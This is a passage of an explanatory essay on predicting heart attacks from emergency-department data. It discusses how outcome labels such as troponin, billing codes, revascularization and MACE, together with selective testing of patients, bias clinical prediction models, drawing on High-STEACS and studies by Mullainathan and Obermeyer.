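# Predicting heart attacks from emergency-room data: how outcome labels and training patients shape a clinical model

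## The emergency-department decision and the model built to support it

A heart attack, or myocardial infarction (MI), is the death of heart muscle when its blood supply stops or falls short. Prompt treatment limits the damage, but the symptoms are vague, and emergency-department staff have to decide quickly who needs expensive and sometimes risky heart tests. A clinical prediction model can help by using what staff know about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient is having a heart attack. Developers fit such a model to the records of past patients. However, the outcome in those records is only a proxy for a heart attack, and it often exists only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Future patients may also differ from the ones used to fit the model.

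### From triage to treatment

An invented patient, a 58-year-old man, arrives at an emergency department with a tight chest and nausea. Chest pain is the second most common complaint in US emergency departments, according to the current US guideline, *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2025). Most people who arrive with it do not have an acute coronary problem. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of testing decisions at a large US hospital, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) note that even a life-threatening blockage may cause only mild squeezing, breathlessness, nausea or weakness, and that acid reflux, a virus or a strained muscle can cause the same symptoms.

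The man should have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, within ten minutes of arriving. It is cheap and painless. Staff look first for a raised ST segment, the part of the trace after each heartbeat's main spike. The danger is that an ECG can be falsely reassuring. In a US registry that Rao and colleagues cite, 11% of patients eventually diagnosed with ST-elevation heart attack had a first ECG that did not show it. Of those patients, 72.4% had a diagnostic ECG within 90 minutes of the first, which is why the guideline committee wants repeat recordings when suspicion stays high.

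The man next has a blood test for troponin, a heart-muscle protein whose level in the blood rises when heart muscle is damaged. A level above the 99th percentile of a reference population indicates injury, and each manufacturer's test has its own cut-off. To diagnose a heart attack, doctors must also see the level rise or fall between samples and believe that a shortage of blood caused the injury. The man therefore waits for a second sample, which is taken after one to two hours with a high-sensitivity test or three to six hours with a conventional one. A sample taken soon after the pain begins can be normal in someone who is having a heart attack. But with two high-sensitivity samples, the best protocols identify a group of patients of whom fewer than one in 200 is having one.

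If his ECG is unremarkable and his troponin slightly raised, neither result shows whether an artery is blocked, and as Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress, no test done in the emergency department can. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the coronary arteries, injects dye and looks for blockages on X-ray. The procedure costs tens of thousands of dollars, delivers a large dose of radiation and can damage an artery, injure the kidneys or cause a stroke. In pooled data from seven trials, going in through the wrist instead of the groin cut deaths by 24% and major bleeding by 51% in relative terms.

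A stress test is the less invasive option. The man exercises on a treadmill, or takes a drug that makes his heart work harder, while monitors check for signs that his heart is not getting enough blood. The test costs thousands of dollars. A negative result spares him catheterization, but if the result is positive, he needs the procedure anyway and has lost time.

The choice between these routes depends on urgency. If his first ECG had shown ST elevation, he would have gone straight to catheterization, with the aim of opening the artery within 90 minutes of first medical contact. Each half-hour of delay is associated with a 7.5% relative increase in deaths within a year. Without ST elevation, Rao and colleagues recommend catheterization within about two hours for unstable patients and consider it reasonable within 24 hours for those at high risk. Low-risk patients with normal troponin should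 preferably have a stress test or a CT scan of the coronary arteries first. Advanced kidney disease, dementia, a high risk of bleeding or the man's own wishes can each be a reason not to catheterize him, so a record without a catheterization does not prove that the arteries were clear.

If the cardiologist finds a treatable blockage, the man gets a stent, a small metal tube that holds the artery open, or in severe cases bypass surgery. Both are forms of revascularization, which means restoring blood flow. In pooled trials of patients without ST elevation, routine catheterization, with revascularization where suitable, lowered the odds of death or heart attack by 18% compared with catheterizing only selected patients. The trials that established this benefit date from the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the guideline committee acknowledges that nobody knows whether they would give the same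 results with current drugs and techniques.

An emergency visit can also end in discharge. Before stress tests and catheterization became widespread, emergency departments missed between 2% and 11% of blockages. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 visits between 2010 and 2015, excluding patients who were 80 or over or already gravely ill. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients went on to receive a stent or bypass. The other 85% bore the cost and risk of testing without receiving either treatment. In *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, a set of lecture slides, Obermeyer bases his case for prediction on the argument that a positive test opens the way to treatment, while a negative one brings only cost and risk. He notes that this assumes patients gain nothing from knowing that their arteries are clear,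 which many patients would dispute.

### Heart attacks and acute coronary syndromes

An acute coronary syndrome (ACS) is a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. It usually happens when a fatty deposit in the wall of a coronary artery ruptures or erodes and a clot forms on it. The guideline committee divides ACS into three conditions on a continuum, and a patient can move between them within hours.

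In unstable angina, the heart gets too little blood, but troponin tests show no significant muscle death. In a non-ST-elevation MI (NSTEMI), muscle has died and troponin is raised, but the ECG lacks the ST elevation that would call for immediate catheterization. The ECG may be normal, and the artery may be only partly blocked. An ST-elevation MI (STEMI) usually means a completely blocked artery. The ECG criterion is ST elevation of at least 1 millimetre in two neighbouring leads (a lead is one of the ECG's twelve views of the heart). The cut-offs are higher in two of the chest leads, where they depend on sex and, for men, on age.

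The terms "heart attack" and "ACS" therefore overlap but do not mean the same thing. Unstable angina is an ACS but not a heart attack. The standard classification of heart attacks also includes type 2, which is not an ACS. In type 2, the heart needs more oxygen than it receives, without a new clot, as can happen in severe anaemia. Rao and colleagues limit their advice to type 1, which is caused by a clot. A troponin result alone cannot distinguish the two types, which matters for treatment because a stent does not treat anaemia.

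Some cardiologists object to classifying heart attacks by the ST segment and would rather classify them by whether a coronary artery is blocked. They use the term occlusion MI (OMI) for a heart attack caused by an acutely blocked, or nearly blocked, coronary artery. *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction* cites pooled data on more than 40,000 NSTEMI patients. At catheterization, about 25% of them had a totally blocked artery, or 34% counting near-total blockages. The paper also reports that the STEMI criteria catch only 35% to 44% of acute blockages, and that NSTEMI patients with a blocked artery die at twice the rate of those without one.

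This is a serious criticism of the older scheme, but the evidence is less settled than it appears from the numbers. The review *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* states that OMI has no internationally accepted definition, and *Occlusion myocardial infarction in type I NSTEMI* warns of important methodological limitations in the earlier studies. These patients die more often, but that does not establish that faster catheterization would have saved them.

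### What the practitioner wants and what her records hold

Suppose a practitioner at this hospital wants a model to help with decisions about patients like the 58-year-old man. For each past visit she has a pair (x, y). The x is the patient's features, such as age, vital signs, earlier diagnoses and main symptom. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used 16,405 features per visit, all available when the visit began, because a doctor's note completed afterwards might already contain the outcome. The y, also called the label, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It is 1 if the event is in the record and 0 if it is not.

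Let P be the probability distribution that past pairs came from, which describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. The patients she will have to act on come from another distribution, Q. She doesn't know either distribution, but she has a finite sample from P and no data yet from Q.

Write h = 1 for a patient who really is having a heart attack, and r = 1 for a patient whose outcome somebody established and recorded. The quantity she wants is

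Q(h = 1 | x),

the probability that a future patient with features x is having a heart attack. What she can estimate from her data is

P(y = 1 | x, r = 1),

the probability of the recorded outcome among past patients who had those features and a record. The recorded outcome has replaced the heart attack, patients without a record have dropped out, and the past has taken the place of the future.

In a public dataset from a US emergency department, 2,437 visits led to catheterization within ten days, and in 796 of them (32.7%) the patient had a stent or bypass (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*). If y means revascularization (a stent or bypass), those 2,437 visits have an informative label. Another 65,854 visits led to neither catheterization nor a stress test, and no one knows what a cardiologist would have found in those patients. Even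 a catheterized patient who had a small heart attack has y = 0 if doctors treated it with drugs alone.

Ten times as many records of the same kind would let her estimate P(y = 1 | x, r = 1) more precisely, but would not bring that probability any closer to Q(h = 1 | x).

Even if she knew Q(h = 1 | x) exactly, she would face another limit, because x includes little of what the doctor at the bedside learns from how the man looks and how he describes the pain. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data, the only symptom available was the one the triage nurse judged most important. A probability given x is therefore an average over people whose records are alike but who may look quite different to the doctor.

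### Testing a model on ten invented patients

For now, we assume that every recorded outcome is correct. The practitioner has data on ten patients. She fits her model to the first four, the training set, and keeps the other six as a held-out set.

| Patient | Set | Predicted risk | Heart attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | 95% | Yes |
| 2 | Training | 85% | Yes |
| 3 | Training | 75% | Yes |
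| 4 | Training | 45% | No |
| 5 | Held-out | 90% | Yes |
| 6 | Held-out | 80% | Yes |
| 7 | Held-out | 70% | No |
| 8 | Held-out | 60% | No |
| 9 | Held-out | 50% | No |
| 10 | Held-out | 40% | No |

The held-out patients are a fairer test of the model than the training patients. The four predicted risks for the training patients add up to 3.0 expected heart attacks, and three occurred, but fitting adjusts the model until its predictions agree with these same outcomes, and a flexible enough model could memorize them. In real data, she should split by patient rather than by visit, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did. Otherwise the same person can appear in both the training and held-out sets, and the model can score well on that person by using what it memorized in training.

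The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. Ranking by chance would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. The held-out set has two patients with heart attacks and four without, so there are eight pairs to compare. Patients 5 and 6, who had the heart attacks, have higher predicted risks than the other four, so the model ranks all eight pairs correctly and the AUC is 1. If patient 6's predicted risk were 65%, he would rank below patient 7, and the AUC would be 7/8, or about 0.88.

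The other check is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome, and the same holds at every other level of risk. This model is poorly calibrated. Its predictions for the six held-out patients add up to 3.9 heart attacks, but only two occurred, so the average predicted risk is 65% and the observed rate is 33%. The model ranks these patients perfectly even though its predicted risks are, on average, about twice as high as they should be. In practice, six patients would be far too few to establish this, so analysts group hundreds or thousands of patients by predicted risk and compare each group's average predicted risk with its observed rate.

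Halving every prediction lowers the expected number of heart attacks to 1.95, close to the two that occurred, and leaves the AUC at 1 because the patients' order does not change. It does change the practitioner's decisions. If she recommends catheterization at a risk of 40% or more, she sends all six patients for it under the original predictions, four of them needlessly. Under the halved predictions, she sends only patients 5 and 6, the two who are having heart attacks. A model that gives every patient a risk of 33% has the opposite problem. It is right on average, but its AUC is 0.5 and it cannot help her choose between any two patients.

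She drew the held-out set from the same records as the training set, so it is also a sample from P and has any problems present in the labels and the selection of patients. Performance on it estimates only how well the model would do on similar patients whose outcomes are recorded the same way.

### The choices she has to make

She has to choose a label before fitting the model. Revascularization, a raised troponin and a major adverse cardiac event (MACE, a combined outcome such as death, later heart attack or dangerous arrhythmia within 30 days) are all in common use, and they identify different patients. The label partly determines which patients she can train the model on. Revascularization restricts her to people whom doctors sent for catheterization, while 30-day events are available for nearly everyone but include deaths unrelated to the heart.

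The loss function is the penalty for wrong predictions that training is designed to minimize. It determines how the model trades some errors against others, for instance whether a missed heart attack counts more than a false alarm. The risk threshold, the predicted risk above which the model prompts action, is a separate choice that depends on the cost of testing and the benefit of treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer use 2%, the 30-day risk of an adverse event at which existing clinical rules recommend that doctors consider testing. A threshold that low is usable only if the model's small probabilities are accurate, which a high AUC does not guarantee.

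She also has to plan for dataset shift, which is any difference between the distribution of her training data and that of the patients she will use the model on. She can anticipate some of these differences. For example, if her hospital replaces its conventional troponin test with a high-sensitivity one, more patients will have detectable troponin even though they are no sicker than before. Someone has to know to check the model before it is used for the next patient with chest tightness.

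## Which recorded outcome stands for a heart attack

The practitioner first chooses which column in her records will serve as y. Suppose that the 58-year-old man's troponin peaks at 38 nanograms per litre (ng/L), that a cardiologist finds a narrowed but open artery, and that he goes home on drugs and stays well. His troponin is above the 34 ng/L cut-off for men on one common high-sensitivity test, so by that test he has damaged heart muscle. It would have passed as normal on the same manufacturer's older test, which Scottish hospitals used with a cut-off of 40 or 50 ng/L. His discharge code depends on whether the doctor wrote "NSTEMI" or "chest pain". If y records a stent, a blocked artery or further trouble within 30 days, he is a 0. The same man could therefore be a 1 or a 0 in the training data, depending on the test his hospital used, what the doctor wrote and which column she chose.

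In their lecture slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan treat "What is ACS?" (acute coronary syndrome) as a question about data. The physiology is clear enough, but researchers still have to choose which variable the model predicts. They choose a blockage found on catheterization, which they call a good but imperfect proxy.

### Six candidate labels

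Measured against a true heart attack, each label in common use has its own false positives and false negatives.

| Label | Who creates it, and when | Wrongly includes | Wrongly omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin above a cut-off | The laboratory, within hours of arrival | People with heart-muscle damage from another cause, such as inflammation | People who gave blood too early, or not at all |
| Discharge or billing code | A doctor writes the diagnosis and a coder translates it, at discharge or later | People whose working diagnosis later proved wrong | People who went home with "chest pain" or "reflux" |
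| Adjudicated diagnosis | Physicians who read the whole record, often months later | Unclear cases that the readers resolve the wrong way | People whose records the readers never see or cannot judge |
| Revascularization | A cardiologist or surgeon, hours to weeks later | People with a long-standing narrowing that did not cause the symptoms | People whose heart attack doctors treated with drugs alone |
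| OMI on catheterization | The cardiologist who reads the X-ray images, during the procedure | People with an old blockage | People whose artery reopened before the procedure, and all heart attacks without a blocked artery |
| 30-day MACE | Hospitals and death registries, over the following month | People who died of something else, if the study counts all deaths | People whom prompt treatment saved from a further event |

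Of the six labels, only troponin is measured by a machine, and someone still has to order the test. The other five depend on what doctors suspected, wrote down, did or looked for. Revascularization and OMI also require a catheterization, so neither label is informative for most emergency patients.

Billing codes are the easiest label to collect but the least detailed. In the first year of High-STEACS, a Scottish trial of troponin testing, physicians reviewed every later heart attack. After that year, the investigators had only diagnostic codes. In *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023) therefore switched from counting only clot-related heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths to counting any heart attack and any death.

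### The universal definition, before and after August 2026

American, European and international heart societies jointly publish the official universal definition of a heart attack, or myocardial infarction (MI). Until August 2026, the version in force was the *Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2018). According to the summary in *Myocardial Infarction*, in the journal *American Family Physician*, an acute MI required both a changing troponin level, with at least one value above the 99th percentile, and reason to suspect ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) from symptoms, the ECG or imaging.

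A patient who meets only the troponin condition has myocardial injury without infarction. The 2018 document also describes numbered types of infarction, including type 1 (caused by a clot) and type 2 (caused by an oxygen shortage without a new clot).

The Fifth Universal Definition has replaced that document, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026). The new definition replaces the numbered types with three categories, which *Top Things to Know*, Nedungadi's (2026) summary for the American Heart Association, lists as primary MI, caused by an acute problem in a coronary artery; secondary MI, caused by an imbalance of oxygen supply and demand due to another acute condition; and procedure-related MI, a complication of a heart procedure.

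This changes which patients are labelled 1 and which 0, as well as the names. In an article for the European Society of Cardiology (2026), the task force's chairs explain that type 1 covered only clots on fatty deposits, while primary MI also covers spasm, a clot that travelled from elsewhere, and spontaneous dissection, a tear in the artery wall that mostly affects women. A woman with such a tear is labelled 0 under "type 1" and 1 under "primary".

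Secondary MI has stricter criteria than type 2 MI had. Doctors must now find either obstructive coronary disease without an acute coronary problem, or injury severe enough to impair the movement of part of the heart wall or leave dead muscle visible on imaging. An anaemic patient with chest pain, a raised troponin and clear arteries could have been diagnosed with a type 2 heart attack last year, but could now be diagnosed with injury without infarction.

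Doctors also found the old scheme's numbers hard to apply, which led to inconsistent diagnoses, according to one of the chairs in the European Society of Cardiology's press release (2026). Billing codes for the new categories are still only a proposal. HCPLive's *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction Replaces Numerical MI Type System* (2026) says the new definition is a consensus statement that hospitals apply alongside their own guidelines, so adoption will probably be uneven.

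The practitioner's past patients were diagnosed under a different definition from the one that will apply to her future patients. She can't just convert the old diagnoses to the new definition, because the new test for secondary MI often depends on imaging that nobody ordered at the time.

### A more sensitive test finds more heart attacks

Even under a fixed definition, the number of heart attacks recorded depends on the blood test. The High-STEACS trial (Shah, Anand and colleagues, 2018, *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*) is unusually good evidence for this because its laboratories ran the old and the new troponin test on the same blood. It enrolled 48,282 consecutive emergency patients at ten Scottish hospitals between 2013 and 2016. At first, doctors saw only the older test's results. The hospitals then switched to the high-sensitivity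 test, with half randomly assigned to switch early and half late. The older test had the same cut-off for men and women, either 40 or 50 ng/L depending on the hospital. The new test had a cut-off of 34 ng/L for men and 16 ng/L for women, because healthy women have less troponin in their blood.

On the new test, 10,360 patients had results above the new cut-offs. The old test had missed 1,771 of them, and 83% of those were women. Physicians then read the records of all 10,360 and, where they could, assigned a diagnosis under the third universal definition, which was current at the time. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) gives the counts for each sex.

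| Diagnosis | Women: old test | Women: new test | Rise | Men: old test | Men: new test | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any raised troponin | 3,521 | 4,991 | 42% | 5,068 | 5,369 | 6% |
| Type 1 MI | 1,609 | 2,010 | 25% | 2,904 | 3,018 | 4% |
| Type 2 MI | 505 | 700 | 39% | 515 | 560 | 9% |
| Injury without infarction | 1,000 | 1,673 | 67% | 1,014 | 1,137 | 12% |

(The paper puts the rise in type 1 MI among men at 6%, but its own counts give 4%.)

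If the new test's diagnoses are the standard, the old test detected 96% of type 1 heart attacks in men and 80% in women. A model fitted to the old results would have been trained on data that labelled one in five women with a type 1 heart attack as negative. The standard is provisional, because nobody adjudicated patients below the new cut-offs. The trial also changed the test and the cut-offs together, so its results don't show how much each contributed, though the cut-off fell much further for women, who received most of the extra diagnoses.

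The lower cut-off does not necessarily give a better label. Among the newly identified patients for whom the physicians agreed on a diagnosis, only 33% had a type 1 heart attack, and 51% had injury without infarction. Within a year, 15% of the newly identified patients had a further heart attack or cardiovascular death when doctors could not see the new result, and 12% when they could. After adjustment there was no clear difference (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.61). The 99th percentile is calculated from healthy people, so about one in a hundred of them will exceed it. Shah and colleagues question whether it should be used to diagnose heart attacks at all.

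The trial's tables also show how many of the same 48,282 people were positive under each of several labels. About 21% had a raised troponin on the new test, about 13% had an adjudicated heart attack of type 1 or 2, and 10% had type 1. Only 5.4% (2,614 patients) had a stent or bypass within 30 days, and 299 of them had no raised troponin. Those 299 may have had unstable angina or a long-standing narrowed coronary artery, but on this definition they did not have a heart attack. The choice of label can therefore change the apparent frequency of the outcome about fourfold.

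### When the label's errors differ between patients

Does a label that misses heart attacks spoil the model? That depends on whose heart attacks it misses. Let r(x) be the true risk, the probability that a patient with features x really is having a heart attack. (This is a different quantity from the marker r = 1 for patients with a recorded outcome.) Let sens(x), the label's sensitivity, be the share of heart attacks among such patients that get y = 1. Let spec(x), its specificity, be the share of patients without a heart attack who get y = 0. A positive label comes either from a heart attack that the label catches or from a false alarm, so

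P(recorded | x) = sens(x)·r(x) + (1 − spec(x))·(1 − r(x)).

With unlimited data, a model can at best estimate the left-hand side. Collecting the terms in r(x) gives

P(recorded | x) = (1 − spec(x)) + (sens(x) + spec(x) − 1)·r(x).

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every patient and add up to more than 1, this is a straight line that rises with r(x). The predicted risks are then wrong, but the patients stay in the right order. The practitioner could recover the true risks if she knew the two error rates. When sensitivity varies with x, patients lie on different lines, and their order can change.

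Lee and colleagues report that after the Scottish hospitals adopted the new test, 57% of men with a type 1 heart attack had a stent or bypass, compared with 35% of women. If y means revascularization, those percentages are the label's sensitivities for men and women. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% for both sexes, close to the 0.8% of trial patients with a normal troponin who had a stent or bypass. Suppose also that a man and a woman each have a true risk of 10%.

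- Man: 0.57 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 6.6%
- Woman: 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 4.4%

With a risk threshold of 5%, the model prompts a test for him but not for her. She would need a true risk of about 16.5% to get his score. The model would look accurate on held-out data, because about 6.6% of such men and 4.4% of such women have y = 1. Removing sex from the features would help only to the extent that the other features don't predict it, and would also discard any real difference in risk between men and women.

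A model that uses treatment as its label for heart attacks will underestimate women's risk even if the treatment gap reflects sound medicine. The gap may be medically justified, because the women in the trial with raised troponin were older than the men (75 on average against 68) and some of their heart attacks may have had no blockage to open. But age alone does not account for the gap, which also appeared when the investigators looked separately at patients above and below the median age. Treatment is easier to defend as a label if the practitioner wants to predict who will receive a stent, but then she should say that the model estimates the chance of receiving one.

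### Labels that depend on the use of care

A label's sensitivity can depend on habits as well as biology. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) looked at which features in medical records best predicted a stroke. An accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis were among the strongest predictors, though none is an obvious cause of stroke.

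Their explanation is that a stroke is recorded only if the patient notices symptoms and seeks care, and a doctor then orders the tests and makes the diagnosis. People who have colonoscopies and see a doctor about their sinuses use health care, so their strokes are more likely to be recorded. In the formula, a past colonoscopy raises sens(x) without changing r(x). The list of predictors doesn't prove this, as some of these features might be indirectly linked to stroke. Because the recorded outcome is the product of sens(x) and r(x), fitting a model to it can't separate the two.

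Mullainathan and Obermeyer also point out that the features x in health data have the same defect as the label y. A patient with no earlier diagnosis of heart disease may have healthy arteries or may never have seen a cardiologist. For chest pain, this means a model could assign a higher risk to a frequent hospital visitor than to an equally ill man who avoids doctors. If the hospital then tests more of its frequent visitors, it will find more disease in them, and the next round of training data will be even more skewed toward them.

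Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that an algorithm that predicts a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale. They consider this bias harder to detect than other forms. A model trained on a faulty label can still pass the usual audit in every racial group, because that audit compares predictions with the same label.

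The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care, examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The programmes were for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted future costs. Cost is related to need, since sick people need expensive care, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care.

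The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with one that combined costs and health, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. They left the rest of the method largely unchanged, so this drop is strong evidence that the label caused the bias.

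Revascularization resembles cost in this respect. A patient gets y = 1 only if a hospital did something expensive for him.

### Outcomes that treatment has changed

A label can mislead even when it is recorded without error. The standard example is a US research project from the 1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat those at low risk at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the models, which produced readable rules, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics did die less often than other patients, because hospitals knew that pneumonia is dangerous for them and often sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk.

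The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but nobody could inspect it for this rule or others like it, so the team decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model that shows each feature's contribution as a curve or a single number. The asthma effect appeared in that model too, and a doctor could see it and remove it.

Medical records capture death about as reliably as they capture anything, so label noise can't explain the asthma rule. The model correctly estimated asthmatics' risk of death under the care they were receiving. The doctors wanted to know the risk if they sent a patient home, but their past decisions had left little evidence of that in the data.

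The same can happen with 30-day MACE. Suppose that 40% of patients whose ECGs show an obvious heart attack would die or have another heart attack within a month if untreated. Treatment lowers this to 10%, and doctors treat 95% of the group, so the recorded rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%. A second group has vague symptoms and an untreated risk of 15%. Doctors treat none of them, so their recorded rate is also 15%. A model that fits these records perfectly ranks the second group above the first. A hospital that used it to decide who could wait would make the first group wait, even though their risk without treatment is higher.

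Study teams can avoid this by counting the first heart attack, or the stent itself, as an event. A promptly treated patient then gets y = 1. But the label then has all the faults of diagnosis and revascularization, including the difference between men and women. Treatment can also create an event, because under the new universal definition a stent complication that causes acute ischaemia and heart-muscle injury within 30 days is an MI.

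It is hard to say how much treatment changes recorded outcomes in practice. High-STEACS gives a hint, because doctors never saw the result for some of the patients whom only the new test identified. Of these patients, 63.0% had a heart attack or died within five years, compared with 53.9% of similar patients whose doctors did see the result. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares event rates in the two groups, was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.94). Lee and colleagues present this as an observational result, and the one-year comparison showed no clear effect, so I would not rely on the exact figure.

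Across the trial, the improvement was concentrated in patients with injury but no infarction. This is a problem for a model that predicts only heart attacks, because the patients who gained most from an abnormal result may be labeled as negatives.

### Would expert review or a composite outcome solve the problem?

One could argue that these problems are a reason not to rely on easily collected labels. Practitioners should instead, on this view, have experts review each record or combine several outcomes so that one covers the gaps in another.

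A physician who reads the whole record can tell a clot from severe anaemia, a distinction that troponin values and most billing codes don't capture. In High-STEACS, two physicians reviewed each record independently, without knowing which test had guided care, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed about type 1 MI in 11.6% of patients and about the diagnosis in general in 21.7%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76 for type 1 MI and 0.70 for the diagnosis in general. This agreement is respectable, but a model's apparent errors on such a label will include cases on which cardiologists differ.

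The larger problem is the records that reviewers don't see or can't use. The Scottish panel read only the records of patients above the troponin cut-off, so everyone else was labelled negative by default. Of those negatives, 42% had a second troponin test within 24 hours. Many of the rest probably didn't need one, but some may have been tested too early to detect a heart attack. The panel also could not classify 12% of the records it read because they held too little information.

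*Validation of the myocardial-ischaemic-injury-index machine learning algorithm* later used the trial's patients to test a heart-attack algorithm. It excluded patients whose diagnosis the panel could not adjudicate. It also excluded patients with STEMI, because the algorithm's original development had done so. Both exclusions are defensible, but the result describes only patients whose diagnosis could be settled, and a doctor in the emergency department doesn't know in advance which patients those are.

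Obermeyer and Mullainathan make a more basic objection: a model trained on experts' judgements learns to automate them, along with any biases, although it was built to find what doctors miss. I think this is right for patients whose arteries nobody examined. The objection is weaker where reviewers have a later test result or a death certificate that the emergency doctor lacked, because their label then contains information the original judgement did not.

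Composite outcomes, such as heart attack or death, also cover untested patients and supply more events to learn from, but most of those events may be unrelated to heart attacks. In the five-year High-STEACS data, 13,179 patients had a heart attack or died, and 11,626 of them died. Even in the first year, 61% of deaths were not cardiovascular. A model trained on that composite would largely measure age and frailty. It could have an excellent AUC and still be of little use for deciding who needs urgent catheterization. Over 30 days, the share of unrelated deaths should be smaller. A study can also count only cardiac deaths, but it then relies on the accuracy of death certificates.

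Combining labels doesn't cancel their errors either. If revascularization and coded diagnoses both miss more heart attacks in women than in men, a composite of the two will too. The practitioner would do better to keep the components in separate columns, fit a model to each, and look at the patients whose rank changes most between models.

She could also pay experts to review a random sample of records, including some from patients with normal or missing troponin. If enough of the patients sampled had heart attacks, a few hundred records would let her roughly estimate the cheap label's sensitivity in men and in women, then use the formula to make a rough correction. The reviewers would still have to guess about patients who went home without any test that could have shown a blockage.

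## Learning only from patients who were tested

At the hospital that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, only 2.9% of emergency visits have a label that depends on a stress test or catheterization. Such labels are selective, meaning they exist only for patients whom clinicians chose to test. Doctors test the patients who worry them, and much of what worries them is never recorded. If doctors chose patients at random instead, the low testing rate would matter little, because 2.9% of visits to a large hospital is still thousands of patients.

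### What a model learns from tested patients

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men have identical medical records, with the same age, blood pressure and complaint of a tight chest. At the bedside, 200 of them are grey and sweating, and 40% of those have a treatable blockage. The other 800 look well, and 5% of them have a treatable blockage. Doctors test most of the men who look sick and few of the others. For simplicity, the example assumes that a test finds every blockage.

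| | Look ill | Look well | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Men with a blockage | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Men whom doctors test | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Positive tests | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Blockages among untested men | 20 | 38 | 58 |

A model that has only the record must give all 1,000 men the same risk, which should be 12%. If the practitioner trains it on the 190 tested men, it will predict a risk of 62/190, or 33%. The true rate among the 810 untested men is 7%.

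Write t = 1 if doctors test a patient, and y = 1 if a test would find a treatable blockage, whether or not anyone orders one. Then

P(y = 1 | x) = P(t = 1 | x)·P(y = 1 | x, t = 1) + P(t = 0 | x)·P(y = 1 | x, t = 0).

For the invented men this is 0.19 × 33% + 0.81 × 7% = 12%. The practitioner can estimate how often doctors test such patients and how often the tests are positive, but she has no data on the risk among the untested, here 7%. The rate in tested patients equals the rate in all patients only if tested and untested patients with the same x have the same risk, which means the decision to test must depend on no information about risk beyond x.

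Differences between tested and untested patients are less of a problem when x records them. In the hospital's data, tested patients were 58 years old on average and untested ones 42, and 39% of the tested had a history of heart or vascular disease, against 11% of the untested. A model can allow for age and history because it has both, but it can't allow for an unrecorded sign such as a grey face. Good doctors make this bias worse, because the better they are at picking out the ill men, the further the rate among tested men rises above the rate among all the men.

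Medical statisticians met the problem when evaluating diagnostic tests, and it became known as verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it in 1983. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a blockage. A stress test is positive in 60 of these 100 and in 90 of the 900 without a blockage, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity 90%. Doctors then catheterize everyone with a positive result but only a tenth of those with a negative one, which verifies 4 of the 40 missed blockages and 81 of the 810 true negatives. Among verified patients, the sensitivity appears to be 60/64, or 94%, and the specificity 81/171, or 47%. Begg and Greenes showed how to correct the figures, which in this example amounts to counting each verified patient with a negative result ten times. The correction works only if these patients are typical of everyone with a negative result. This again assumes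 that doctors used nothing relevant beyond the recorded data when choosing whom to catheterize.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, including Mullainathan, named the problem "selective labels" in 2017. In bail, one of their main examples, a court learns whether a defendant will skip trial only if a judge releases him, and the judge has seen things in the courtroom that are not in the file. They proposed using differences between judges to address this. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone, so their cases have the fewest missing labels. A researcher can use an algorithm to select some of the defendants these judges released and count them as jailed, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researcher then compares the share of the remaining defendants who skipped trial with the share among those the stricter judge released. This requires the judges to have similar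 caseloads.

### Three repairs that fail

The practitioner might simply record every untested patient as a negative. The model would then estimate

P(t = 1 | x)·P(y = 1 | x, t = 1),

the probability that doctors test a patient and find something. For the 1,000 men, this is 6.2%, about half the true risk. The error is largest where doctors test least, and a group that doctors never test gets a predicted risk of zero however ill its members are. If the aim is to find heart attacks that doctors miss, this label is about the worst available, because it counts every miss as a correct negative.

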